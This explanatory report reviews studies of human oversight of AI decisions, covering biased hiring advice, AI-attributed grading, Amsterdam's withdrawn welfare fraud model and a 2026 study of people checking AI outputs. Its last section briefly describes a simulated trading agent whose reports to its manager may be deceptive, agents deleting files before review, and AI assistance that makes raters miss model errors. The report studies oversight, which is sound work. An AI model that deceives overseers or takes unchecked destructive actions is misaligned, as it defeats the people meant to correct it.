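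Before making any choices, each professional stated how much each of the six characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. They then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third got no advice, a third got advice from the fair model and a third from the generic one. Advised professionals saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic, which the researchers derived with LIME. The researchers also told them which kind of model they had, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

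The researchers measured discrimination by estimating how much an applicant's gender or nationality changed their chance of being chosen when their other characteristics were the same.

### What the advice changed

Professionals rarely followed either model. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the grades. The researchers had predicted that people would follow the fair model more often, but they followed both equally often. They also rated both as equally fair, despite what the researchers had told them. The main problem here was reluctance to use the advice, the opposite of the automation bias that the EU's AI Act warns of.

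This reluctance cost the professionals money. Bankers with the generic model got back an average of 110 points per loan and would have got 120 by following it. Recruiters with the generic model hired people who did 60 sums, while the people the model chose did 65. These differences probably overstate the model's advantage, because the researchers had trained it on the same applicants. Still, the professionals' own choices were no better than random ones.

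Without advice, professionals favoured women and, to some extent, Germans. These preferences came mainly from the recruiters, as the bankers showed no clear preference for either group. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals were still biased against Italians. With the generic model, choices shifted towards men and Germans. Male professionals went from preferring women to preferring men, but the researchers' accounts differ on whether the professionals as a whole did too. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), a shorter conference paper, describes a new bias against women, as does the longer report's executive summary. The longer report's results chapter describes only a weaker bias against men.

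The generic model therefore changed who got hired even though the professionals seldom followed it. Their own preferences also mattered. For example, those who had said they preferred Italians chose Italians more often, with or without advice.

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether an accurate and fair model might help a biased person discriminate. Suppose a woman would do work worth 7 and a man work worth 6, and a recruiter hires the woman only if she seems at least 2 points better. With an accurate model, the recruiter sees a difference of 1 and hires the man. Without it, the recruiter might misjudge them as 8 and 5, and hire the woman. If this happened often, stated preferences should have predicted choices more strongly among professionals who had a model, but they did not. However, this was a weak test, because people who hardly use a model's advice can't use it to discriminate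 more precisely.

### What the professionals said

The researchers later interviewed 13 of the participants. They saw themselves as representing their employer, put its interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. If a company's usual choices are discriminatory, overseers like these may let a model repeat them.

They also thought they could judge individual cases better than an AI and doubted that it could rate an interview. They complained that they never found out whether a decision had been right and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

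Interviews with 13 volunteers suggest reasons for ignoring advice, but they can't establish why 1,411 people did so. Self-reports were also unreliable in the experiment, where professionals who said they had relied on the model were no more likely than other professionals to have followed it.

### Résumé screening in the United States

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the University of Washington experiment, which had 528 online participants in the United States. Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white men, and two others were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic men. The fifth lacked the qualifications, and the researchers discarded any selection that included him.

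The researchers indicated race through names and membership of student and cultural organisations. Separate raters had judged the four qualified candidates' work histories about equally good. Participants had to leave out one of these four, so every choice favoured either the white or the non-white candidates. Someone who ignored race would favour the white candidates half the time.

Each participant made one choice without advice and then three with advice from a simulated AI, in random order. Neutral advice recommended one white and one non-white candidate. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. For moderately biased advice, the researchers measured how often three real language models favoured white candidates and either copied that rate or reversed it.

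The table shows how often participants chose more white than non-white candidates. The high-paid jobs included nurse practitioner and sales engineer, and the low-paid jobs included housekeeper and usher.

| AI advice | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favoured non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
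| Recommended only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Recommended only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Without advice, participants chose about evenly, and the differences between no advice and neutral advice could be due to chance. When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices closely matched its recommendations. For high-paid jobs, the AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. When the AI was severely biased, participants resisted a little but still followed it in 85–91% of decisions.

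Wilson told the University of Washington that people accepted the AI's bias unless it was obvious. But each participant saw only one severely biased set of recommendations. Two white names on one list could be a coincidence, so participants had little chance to notice a pattern, though a recruiter who screens hundreds of applications might.

Participants with a low opinion of the advice were only partly protected from its bias. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-paid jobs, participants who called its advice poor were still 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than without advice. Participants who considered the advice unimportant changed their choices by 4 points on average when the AI was severely biased in line with common stereotypes, for example by recommending only white candidates for high-paid jobs, but by 49 points when severe bias went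 against the stereotypes.

### The effect of an implicit-association test

An implicit-association test measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories. Faster sorting for a pair suggests that the person associates the two categories. Employers sometimes use these tests in training on unconscious bias. Wilson and colleagues gave participants a test about race and social status, randomly assigning them to take it before or after screening résumés.

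Participants who took the test first made less stereotypical choices. They favoured Black and Hispanic candidates about 13% more often for high-paid jobs, and Asian candidates about 13% less often for low-paid ones. Task order had a statistically significant effect on how choices differed between high-paid and low-paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant.

The analysis found that the test changed how participants matched race to jobs overall, but did not find that it changed how strongly they responded to biased advice. The result therefore doesn't show that the test helped people resist the AI. Participants' scores on the test didn't predict their choices, so any benefit may have come from being reminded of stereotypes. A five-minute reminder is worth testing on recruiters, but the evidence does not yet justify relying on it.

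### Why one group followed the model and the other did not

We can roughly estimate how often people in each experiment took the advice by assuming that they otherwise chose as if they had not seen it, with a 50% chance of agreeing with it anyway. The 55% agreement rate in the European experiment then means that people took the advice in 10% of cases, and the 90% rate under severe bias in the American experiment means that they took it in 80%.

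The most likely reason is that Wilson's participants had fewer other grounds for choosing. They had to drop one of four equally qualified candidates, and dropping someone the AI had not recommended was an easy way to settle the tie. Gaudeul's professionals compared applicants who differed in age, education, income and interview score, and many had firm views about these factors. The researchers had also just asked for those views and displayed them in a table, which may have encouraged the professionals to stick to them.

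The advice was simpler in the American experiment, where the AI either recommended a candidate or did not. The European professionals saw up to six grades as well as an overall one, and could find a reason to disagree with any of them. They also had experience in hiring or lending, while most of Wilson's participants had little or none. The warning about discrimination is a less convincing explanation, because professionals ignored the fair model just as often.

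Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed. Researchers could find out by giving recruiters the same biased advice about closely matched candidates and clearly unequal ones. If tie-breaking is the main reason, the advice should matter much more for the matched candidates. In real hiring, the advice would then have the most influence in the middle of the pile, where many applicants are about equally good.

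Wilson's participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often without advice, but this also doesn't prove that they were unbiased. Some may have preferred white candidates and others non-white ones, and their biases cancelled out. Each person made only one choice without advice, which isn't enough to measure an individual's preference.

Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that requiring a human in the loop is not enough to address a discriminatory model's influence on recruiters. The experiment supports this claim for quick choices between similar résumés, but provides less evidence about recruiters who interview candidates and discuss them with colleagues.

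### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

People may also treat identical advice differently depending on where they think it came from. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, each marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to a colleague or an algorithm, and the teacher then gave their own grade.

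The proposed grade of 5 was always wrong. For some teachers, the student had four correct answers and deserved an 8, so the proposed grade was too harsh. For the others, the student had one correct answer and deserved a 2, so it was too lenient.

The researchers call their measure the "grading fairness gap":

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

The gap is the size of a teacher's error on one exercise. A teacher who left a harsh 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3, and one who corrected it to 8 would have a gap of 0. The gap does not compare groups of students, and the experiment did not test for discrimination by race, gender or background.

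| Proposed grade | Fair grade | Average gap, colleague's grade | Average gap, AI's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The often-quoted figure of 22% applies only to harsh grades. The averages in the table differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. After the researchers adjusted for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of 1.38 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). The label had no statistically significant effect for lenient grades, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

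The label mattered less than the proposed grade itself. Teachers made large errors even when they thought a colleague had proposed the grade, although the marked answers made the right grade easy to work out. The label could matter more or less in ordinary grading, where the right grade is less clear.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect of the label mainly to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. Their evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own grade, so the ratings may partly be a justification of that grade. They also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than algorithms for both harsh and lenient grades, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation.

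The result could still matter for discrimination. If an AI grader were more often too harsh with immigrant students, teachers who left its harsh grades alone would pass that bias on. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), a trial registered in January 2026, does measure a gap between groups, by comparing the grades teachers give to identical work under different student names.

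### Three routes from bias to a decision

Bias can reach the final decision in three ways:

- **The model's bias passes through.** The person accepts recommendations that favour one group, as most of Wilson's participants did.
- **The person's own bias enters.** The person departs from a fair recommendation, or selectively follows an unfair one, to suit their own preferences. German professionals remained biased against Italians even with a model that ignored nationality.
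- **The label changes the correction.** The person corrects a mistake less, or more, because they believe it came from an AI, as Greek teachers did with harsh grades.

These routes to discrimination can combine. In the European experiment, the generic model pushed choices towards men and Germans, and professionals' own preferences also affected whom they chose. The label affects how much of the skew in the advice people correct, so it can add to a discriminatory outcome only if the advice is already skewed.

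Each route calls for a different remedy. A fairer model passes less bias on to the people it advises, but does little about a recruiter who overrides it to avoid hiring women. Hiding applicants' names from that recruiter would help, but it wouldn't fix a model that has learned to favour men. If the AI label makes people less careful, an office could teach them to check AI advice as closely as a colleague's. Warnings may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of people who had been warned that an AI could make mistakes later reported noticing errors, compared with 82% of those who had not.

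### How an office could tell the routes apart

We cannot tell from the final decisions alone how discrimination entered them. In a hypothetical example, equally qualified men and women apply for jobs at three offices, and at each office the share of men selected is 14 percentage points higher than the share of women. The table gives invented figures for this gap under different conditions.

| Gap in favour of men, in points | Office A | Office B | Office C |
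|---|---|---|---|
| The model's recommendations alone | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Recruiters without advice | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Recruiters with advice | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| With advice, applicant's gender hidden from recruiters | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Same advice, attributed to a colleague | 14 | 14 | 6 |

In office A, the model's bias carries over into the recruiters' decisions. In office B, only the recruiters are biased. In office C, the model is biased, and the recruiters correct it less because they know the advice comes from an AI.

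A real office could produce such a table by randomly assigning applications to the different conditions:

1. For some applications, it withholds the model's advice until the recruiter has recorded a decision. Comparing these decisions with those made with advice shows how far the model moves the gap.
2. For others, it shows the advice but removes names and other signs of gender. If the gap shrinks, recruiters were reacting to gender themselves. Details such as a women's sports team can still give an applicant away, so a gap that remains is harder to interpret.
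3. To test the label honestly, a colleague and the model rate the same applications independently. Where their ratings agree, the office randomly tells the recruiter about only one of them.

Because the assignment is random, the office can make these comparisons without knowing who would have been the best employee. The comparisons show where a gap comes from, but not whether qualifications justify it. To test this, the office could add applications that are identical except for the name and count how often recruiters treat them differently.

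Small offices would struggle to get clear answers. With 500 men and 500 women and selection rates near 50%, a measured gap is uncertain by about 6 points in either direction. The test of the label requires comparing two such gaps, and the difference between them is uncertain by about 9 points, which is more than the 8-point difference in office C. An office would need about 5,000 applications to detect that difference reliably, so several employers might have to pool their data.

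Most organisations could still take the simpler step of monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, as the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends. The researchers did not test whether this reduces discrimination, but it would reveal a gap that a test of the model alone would miss, such as the one in office B. It would also give the recruiters some of the feedback that the interviewed professionals said they lacked.

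## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Amsterdam planned to have a model called Smart Check take over part of its staff's work by selecting welfare applications for investigation. The city tested both the staff and the model for bias. It chose an interpretable model, corrected a bias found in testing, and left every decision about benefits to employees. It still withdrew Smart Check after a live pilot in 2023, because officials could not show that the model did not discriminate.

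### How Smart Check selected applications

The Dutch national government had already used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three newsrooms. The scandal led the government to resign in 2021.

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 and wanted to avoid such mistakes. The city's stated aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much welfare has to repay the excess (Trouw, *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer*, 2025). It also expected to save €2.4 million a year.

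Under the existing process, a caseworker checked each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first selection from caseworkers, send fewer people to the investigators and find a larger share of applications with errors.

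Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a readable model that adds up a separate score for each feature. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. The model flagged applications with a risk score above 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

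The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes how three employees handled each application the model flagged. One checked whether it needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third, from another department, made the final decision. The city wrote instructions and trained staff to prevent automation bias. Staff could also send investigators an application that the model had not flagged.

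These steps meant that nobody would lose benefits based on the model's output alone. But an investigation is itself a burden and can delay payments that people urgently need. Dutch lawyers disagree about whether a human check after the flag is enough. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on profiling. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025) describes a 2023 ruling that a credit score can itself be such a decision if banks nearly always follow it. The Dutch state's lawyers concluded that selecting someone for extra checks probably counts too. Çapkurt questions the data protection authority's advice that risk profiling is acceptable under five conditions, one of which is that a person meaningfully reviews the case before it has consequences.

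### Labels from past investigations

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled according to whether the application had been worth investigating. It admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation. An investigator might excuse one applicant who forgot to report a change of address, but record another who did the same as worth investigating. If investigators are less forgiving with migrants, the model can learn to give higher scores to features that are common among migrants, even if nationality is not one of its inputs.

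The training data included only people whom someone had already decided to investigate. This is a form of the selective-labels problem that affects research on bail. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

A model trained on such data will overestimate the risk of ordinary applicants. If 50% of training cases but only 7% of new applications are worth investigating, and each kind of application otherwise looks the same in both groups, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real probability of about 9%. In that case, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94 to flag only applications with a real probability above 56%.

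### One model, several verdicts on fairness

Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

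The third row is the product of the first two. The model wrongly flagged about 13.7% of Dutch applicants (34.58% × 39.60%) and about 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants (53.04% × 33.33%), so by this measure it was biased against non-Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate shows no bias against them, because the model was wrong less often when it flagged a non-Dutch applicant than when it flagged a Dutch one.

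The city decided to equalise the false positive share. Officials had considered how needless investigations affect people and wanted to spread that burden evenly. They thought the false discovery rate reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

The measures conflict because the two groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of applications labelled worth investigating. In the table, the model wrongly flagged 13.70% of all Dutch applicants, which was 25.86% of the Dutch applicants not worth investigating. Those not worth investigating were therefore 13.70 / 25.86, or 53%, of all Dutch applicants, which leaves a base rate of 47%. The same calculation gives a base rate of 60% for non-Dutch applicants.

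In each group, a hypothetical model flags half of the applications that are worth investigating, and a third of its flags are wrong.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 470 | 600 |
| Rightly flagged | 235 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 118 | 150 |
| Not worth investigating | 530 | 400 |
| False positive rate | 22% | 38% |

This model is equally reliable for both groups, yet it wrongly flags more non-Dutch people, and there are fewer blameless non-Dutch people for those flags to fall on. In general,

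FPR = TPR × p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR)

- FPR is the false positive rate and FDR the false discovery rate.
- TPR is the share of applications worth investigating that the model finds.
- p is the group's base rate.

If the share of applicants worth investigating (p) differs between groups while the true positive rate (TPR) and false discovery rate (FDR) are the same, the false positive rate (FPR) must differ, unless the model makes no wrong flags. Equalizing the city's own measure, the share of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged, would also leave the FPRs unequal. If the model wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, it would flag 28% of the Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating and 38% of the non-Dutch ones.

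A more accurate model can wrongly flag fewer people in both groups and narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it concludes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. But as long as the groups' base rates differ and the model wrongly flags some people, it cannot close every gap in the table.

The base rates come from investigators' labels, so they may be wrong. Per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the first model flagged about 354 whom investigators also judged worth investigating. If investigators were wrong about 34 of them, or about one in ten, and the Dutch labels were all correct, the false discovery rate would be higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones. This would reverse the only measure that favoured the model.

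### Reweighting the training data

Before the pilot, the city ran the first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

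The city then reweighted the training data by nationality, changing how much each past case counted. Developers gave more weight to Western applicants labelled worth investigating and to non-Western applicants labelled not worth investigating, and less weight to the rest. The table uses invented numbers to show one common way to choose the weights.

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Count in training |
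|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 470 | 1.14 | 535 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 530 | 0.88 | 465 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 600 | 0.89 | 535 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 400 | 1.16 | 465 |

After weighting, both groups have the same base rate in training, so the model is less likely to learn to give higher scores to features common among non-Western applicants. Weighting doesn't change the labels. If an investigator had been unfair to a migrant, the model would still learn from that case to flag similar applications for investigation, though the case would count slightly less.

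In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In the city's internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But reweighting widened the gap in the false discovery rate. The first model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, a gap the city had not examined, and reweighting widened that too.

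Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned of hidden effects like this. He argued that equal results for migrants as a whole might hide unfair treatment of migrant women, and that if the city fixed that, migrant women in certain postcodes might still be worse off.

### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports writes that Smart Check screened all incoming applications from June to August 2023, while the Algorithm Register dates the pilot from April to July. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

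The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had shown the same pattern when the city tested them:

| | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

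Nobody has established why the direction changed, though chance may explain some of it. If the pilot included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, the number for women would be 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time. Investigators' standards may also have contributed, because investigators decided which flags were wrong. If they found fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants, fewer of those flags would count as wrong, and the model would seem to wrongly flag Dutch applicants more often.

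The pilot also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the chance that an investigation would find something hardly changed. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, which would be expected given the mismatch between the training data and ordinary applicants. A higher threshold could have reduced investigations but would not necessarily have removed the bias.

The city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account, reporting that Smart Check appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If so, both accounts have to compare the pilot with earlier data on caseworkers. The joint investigation, however, reports that a person reviewed each application at the same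 time. Lighthouse Reports' account of the extra investigations is more plausible because it fits the low threshold. It is fair to call the bias analysis inconclusive, given a sample of only 1,600 applications.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. He conceded that the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

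### Limits of the journalists' data

Data protection law prevented the city from giving journalists individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind that the organization knows of. The journalists had to trust the totals, but they saw no sign of tampering, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports.

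The city also could not recreate the original division into training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. The totals cover one characteristic at a time, such as sex or citizenship, so they cannot show whether the model treated migrant women unfairly, as de Zwart feared. Lighthouse Reports does not specify which data produced the percentages for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, but their base rates of 47% and 60% resemble those in the training data much more than those among ordinary applications.

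### The recipients' objections and the city's defence

In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop. It objected that features such as year of birth were discriminatory, and that the city was using citizens' personal data without enough transparency or democratic control. It also called the project disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

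The developers removed age and some other features but continued with the project. Elected members of the city council learned of it only in March 2023, after the city had worked on it for years. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said its members had distrusted the model from the start. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and the many changes that recipients have to report.

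The city defended the model by pointing to the harm done by the existing process. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, acknowledged that investigations which found nothing could mean that the city had "wrongly harassed people". Officials hoped that selecting cases better would spare some people this. Before the pilot, the city wrote in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. It had also consulted its data protection officer, an independent data commission and Deloitte, and all three approved.

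The comparison with caseworkers is the strongest part of this defence, because by withdrawing Smart Check the city returned to a process that its own test had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the withdrawal "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet replied that recipients had always said the existing system discriminated.

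Amsterdam has since acknowledged the problem in general terms. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias because every human has it. A second employee checks each decision, and the city planned to carry out random checks as well as those prompted by suspicion, to find out how much bias affects enforcement. The national benefits agency UWV has a similar problem. Its fraud unit fines people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly, according to an internal analysis described in Gore-Langton's *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (2026).

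### Did the safeguards work?

On one reading, Amsterdam's safeguards worked. The city set a fairness standard in advance, found that it could not show the model met it, and stopped after a few months. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

This was mostly due to testing. The staff found Smart Check's bias by counting errors for each group, which they could have done with an opaque model too. Nobody at the city is reported to have found it by reading the model's scores, and it is hard to see how they could have. Doctors had recognised the asthma rule in the pneumonia model as dangerous because they knew how they treated asthma patients. An investigator has no comparable reason to know how much a third registered address should add to someone's risk. The Participation Council did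 object to year of birth, but it needed only a list of features for that, not a readable calculation.

The human checks after each flag don't seem to have contributed much to the withdrawal either. The city needed the results of these checks to count errors, but employees reviewed applications one at a time, and a bias of 22% is visible only across hundreds of them.

On the other reading, the safeguards failed because they could not correct the labels or justify the purpose. De Zwart told the city in November 2023 that the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. He also questioned whether anyone should use past behaviour to judge people this way, and suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Van Trigt (2026) reports in *Amnesty International* that the organisation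 wants governments to ban risk profiling altogether.

The pilot is stronger evidence for this criticism of the labels than for a ban. Reweighting left every doubtful label in place, and the bias tests also relied on investigators' judgements, so neither could show how many people the investigators had judged unfairly. But one short pilot with a badly chosen threshold cannot show that every such model would fail. Whether a city should profile welfare applicants at all is a political question that a more accurate model would not settle.

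Better labels would have to come from randomly chosen applications, judged by investigators who do not know the applicant's background. Amsterdam's planned random checks could provide part of this. They would also mean investigating people whom nobody suspects, and the city had wanted Smart Check to reduce needless investigations.

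## People checking the answers and actions of AI systems

Amsterdam's investigators looked into one welfare application at a time, but someone who checks a language model may have to read pages of text or code on a subject where the model is more capable than they are. People also need to check the actions of AI agents, which use tools and carry out many steps by themselves, and an agent may delete a file before anyone looks. In a 2026 study with 416 raters, people caught many of a model's mistakes, but those who had help from an AI caught far fewer. Missed mistakes can also spread, because developers use human judgements to train models.

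### What people and models each get right

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets:

| What raters had to judge | Items |
|---|---|
| Which statements about a culture are true | 1,227 |
| Which of two chatbot replies a user preferred | 800 |
| Whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task | 640 |
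| Whether an AI's last message was deceptive | 464 |
| The answer to a reasoning puzzle | 300 |
| The answer to a factual question | 300 |
| When law or medicine calls for treating groups differently | 120 |
| Whether an agent's behaviour was suspicious | 106 |

The raters were online workers who do AI-related tasks. For each item, three people answered without help, three with one kind of AI help and three with another. The researchers took the most common answer in each group. They chose datasets on which a test model scored below 70%, so the results describe items that are hard for models and do not show how often models fail in ordinary use.

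Let H be 1 if the people's answer to an item is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let A be the same for the model. Shi and colleagues define two shares of the items:

- Ω = Pr(H = 1, A = 0) is the opportunity, where people are right and the model is wrong.
- R = Pr(H = 0, A = 1) is the risk, where people are wrong and the model is right.

These are the results for people without help and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic:

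| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Someone who picked the right answer whenever either the people or the model had it would reach 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. The gain over the better of the two sources is the smaller of Ω and R, here 12.7 points, so a gain is possible only if both are above zero. If R were zero, people would be right whenever the model was, and always choosing the human answer would do as well as perfect selection.

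If people and the model made unrelated mistakes, both would be wrong on 37.5% × 34.7%, or 13%, of items, and perfect selection would reach 87% accuracy. In fact both were wrong on 22%, so their tendency to err on the same items lowered the maximum accuracy by 9 points.

A second model would improve accuracy less than people do. On the 3,163 test items, picking the correct answer whenever either Sonnet or Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave it would yield 74.9% accuracy. Doing the same with people and either model would yield at least 78.1%. People also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall.

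People's contribution depended on the task. Among robot tasks that named the objects and actions involved, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. In another task, a simulated trader received insider tips and reported to its manager. People correctly judged 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, while Sonnet correctly judged two honest reports that people called deceptive. But Sonnet spotted four deceptive reports that people missed.

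### Help that passed on the model's mistakes

For the first kind of help, raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason, but not how confident the model was in them. For the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered the ones it could with high confidence, and left the rest to the rater.

The table shows how often people were right. Both "no help" rows describe the same answers, sorted by whether Sonnet or Gemini was right when it answered alone.

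| | All items | Items the model got right | Items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, sorted by Sonnet's answers | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| No help, sorted by Gemini's answers | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

With Sonnet's help, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the 65.3% of items that Sonnet got right and fell by 16.1 points on the other 34.7%. The gain added 4.8 points to their overall accuracy and the loss subtracted 5.6, so overall accuracy fell by less than one point. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would hardly notice that people had stopped catching many of Sonnet's errors. The share of items that people got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would now give only about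 72% accuracy instead of 78%.

Listing alternative answers did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but one of its other two answers was right, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception task and 16% on the chatbot replies. In one case, a trader's report disclosed its insider tip. All three raters without help correctly judged the report honest, but all three with Sonnet's help called it deceptive, although they were less confident than the unaided raters.

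Help also made people less likely to reject detailed but unsafe robot plans. They rejected 89.7% of these plans without help and 81.2% or 84.9% with it, depending on the kind of help. However, both kinds raised accuracy by more than 30 points on the items about treating groups differently. Sonnet's help lowered accuracy on the factual questions by 26.3 points, perhaps partly because the assisting model had no access to web search.

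These comparisons are observational. The researchers collected each condition in a separate study, and their records do not show random assignment, so the groups of raters may have differed in skill or care. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so we cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model. But more careful raters should do better whether the model is right or wrong. With both kinds of help, people did better on one set of items and much worse on the other, which is easier to explain by the help itself than by differences between raters.

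Small technical choices can also distort such comparisons. The researchers' software at first discarded 25.8% of unaided answers to the culture questions because raters had typed them in an unexpected format, but it discarded only 0.08% of answers from the group with Gemini's help. This difference accounted for most of that group's apparent advantage on these questions, and the researchers corrected the problem.

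### Choosing between the person and the model

A router is a program that chooses between the human answer and the model's, much as learned deferral does with mammograms. Its accuracy is

a + g − b

- a is the accuracy of the model alone.
- g is the share of items on which the router switches to people who correct the model. It can be at most Ω.
- b is the share of items on which the router switches to people who are wrong when the model is right. It can be at most R.

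Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, statistical adjustment and human-model pairing. For each, they tried several routing rules and kept the one that did best on the test items, which inflates the routers' results. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, human or model. Some routers did help. Across all datasets, the best one for Sonnet and unaided people raised accuracy on the test items from 67.0% to 68.0%. Perfect selection would have reached 79.1%.

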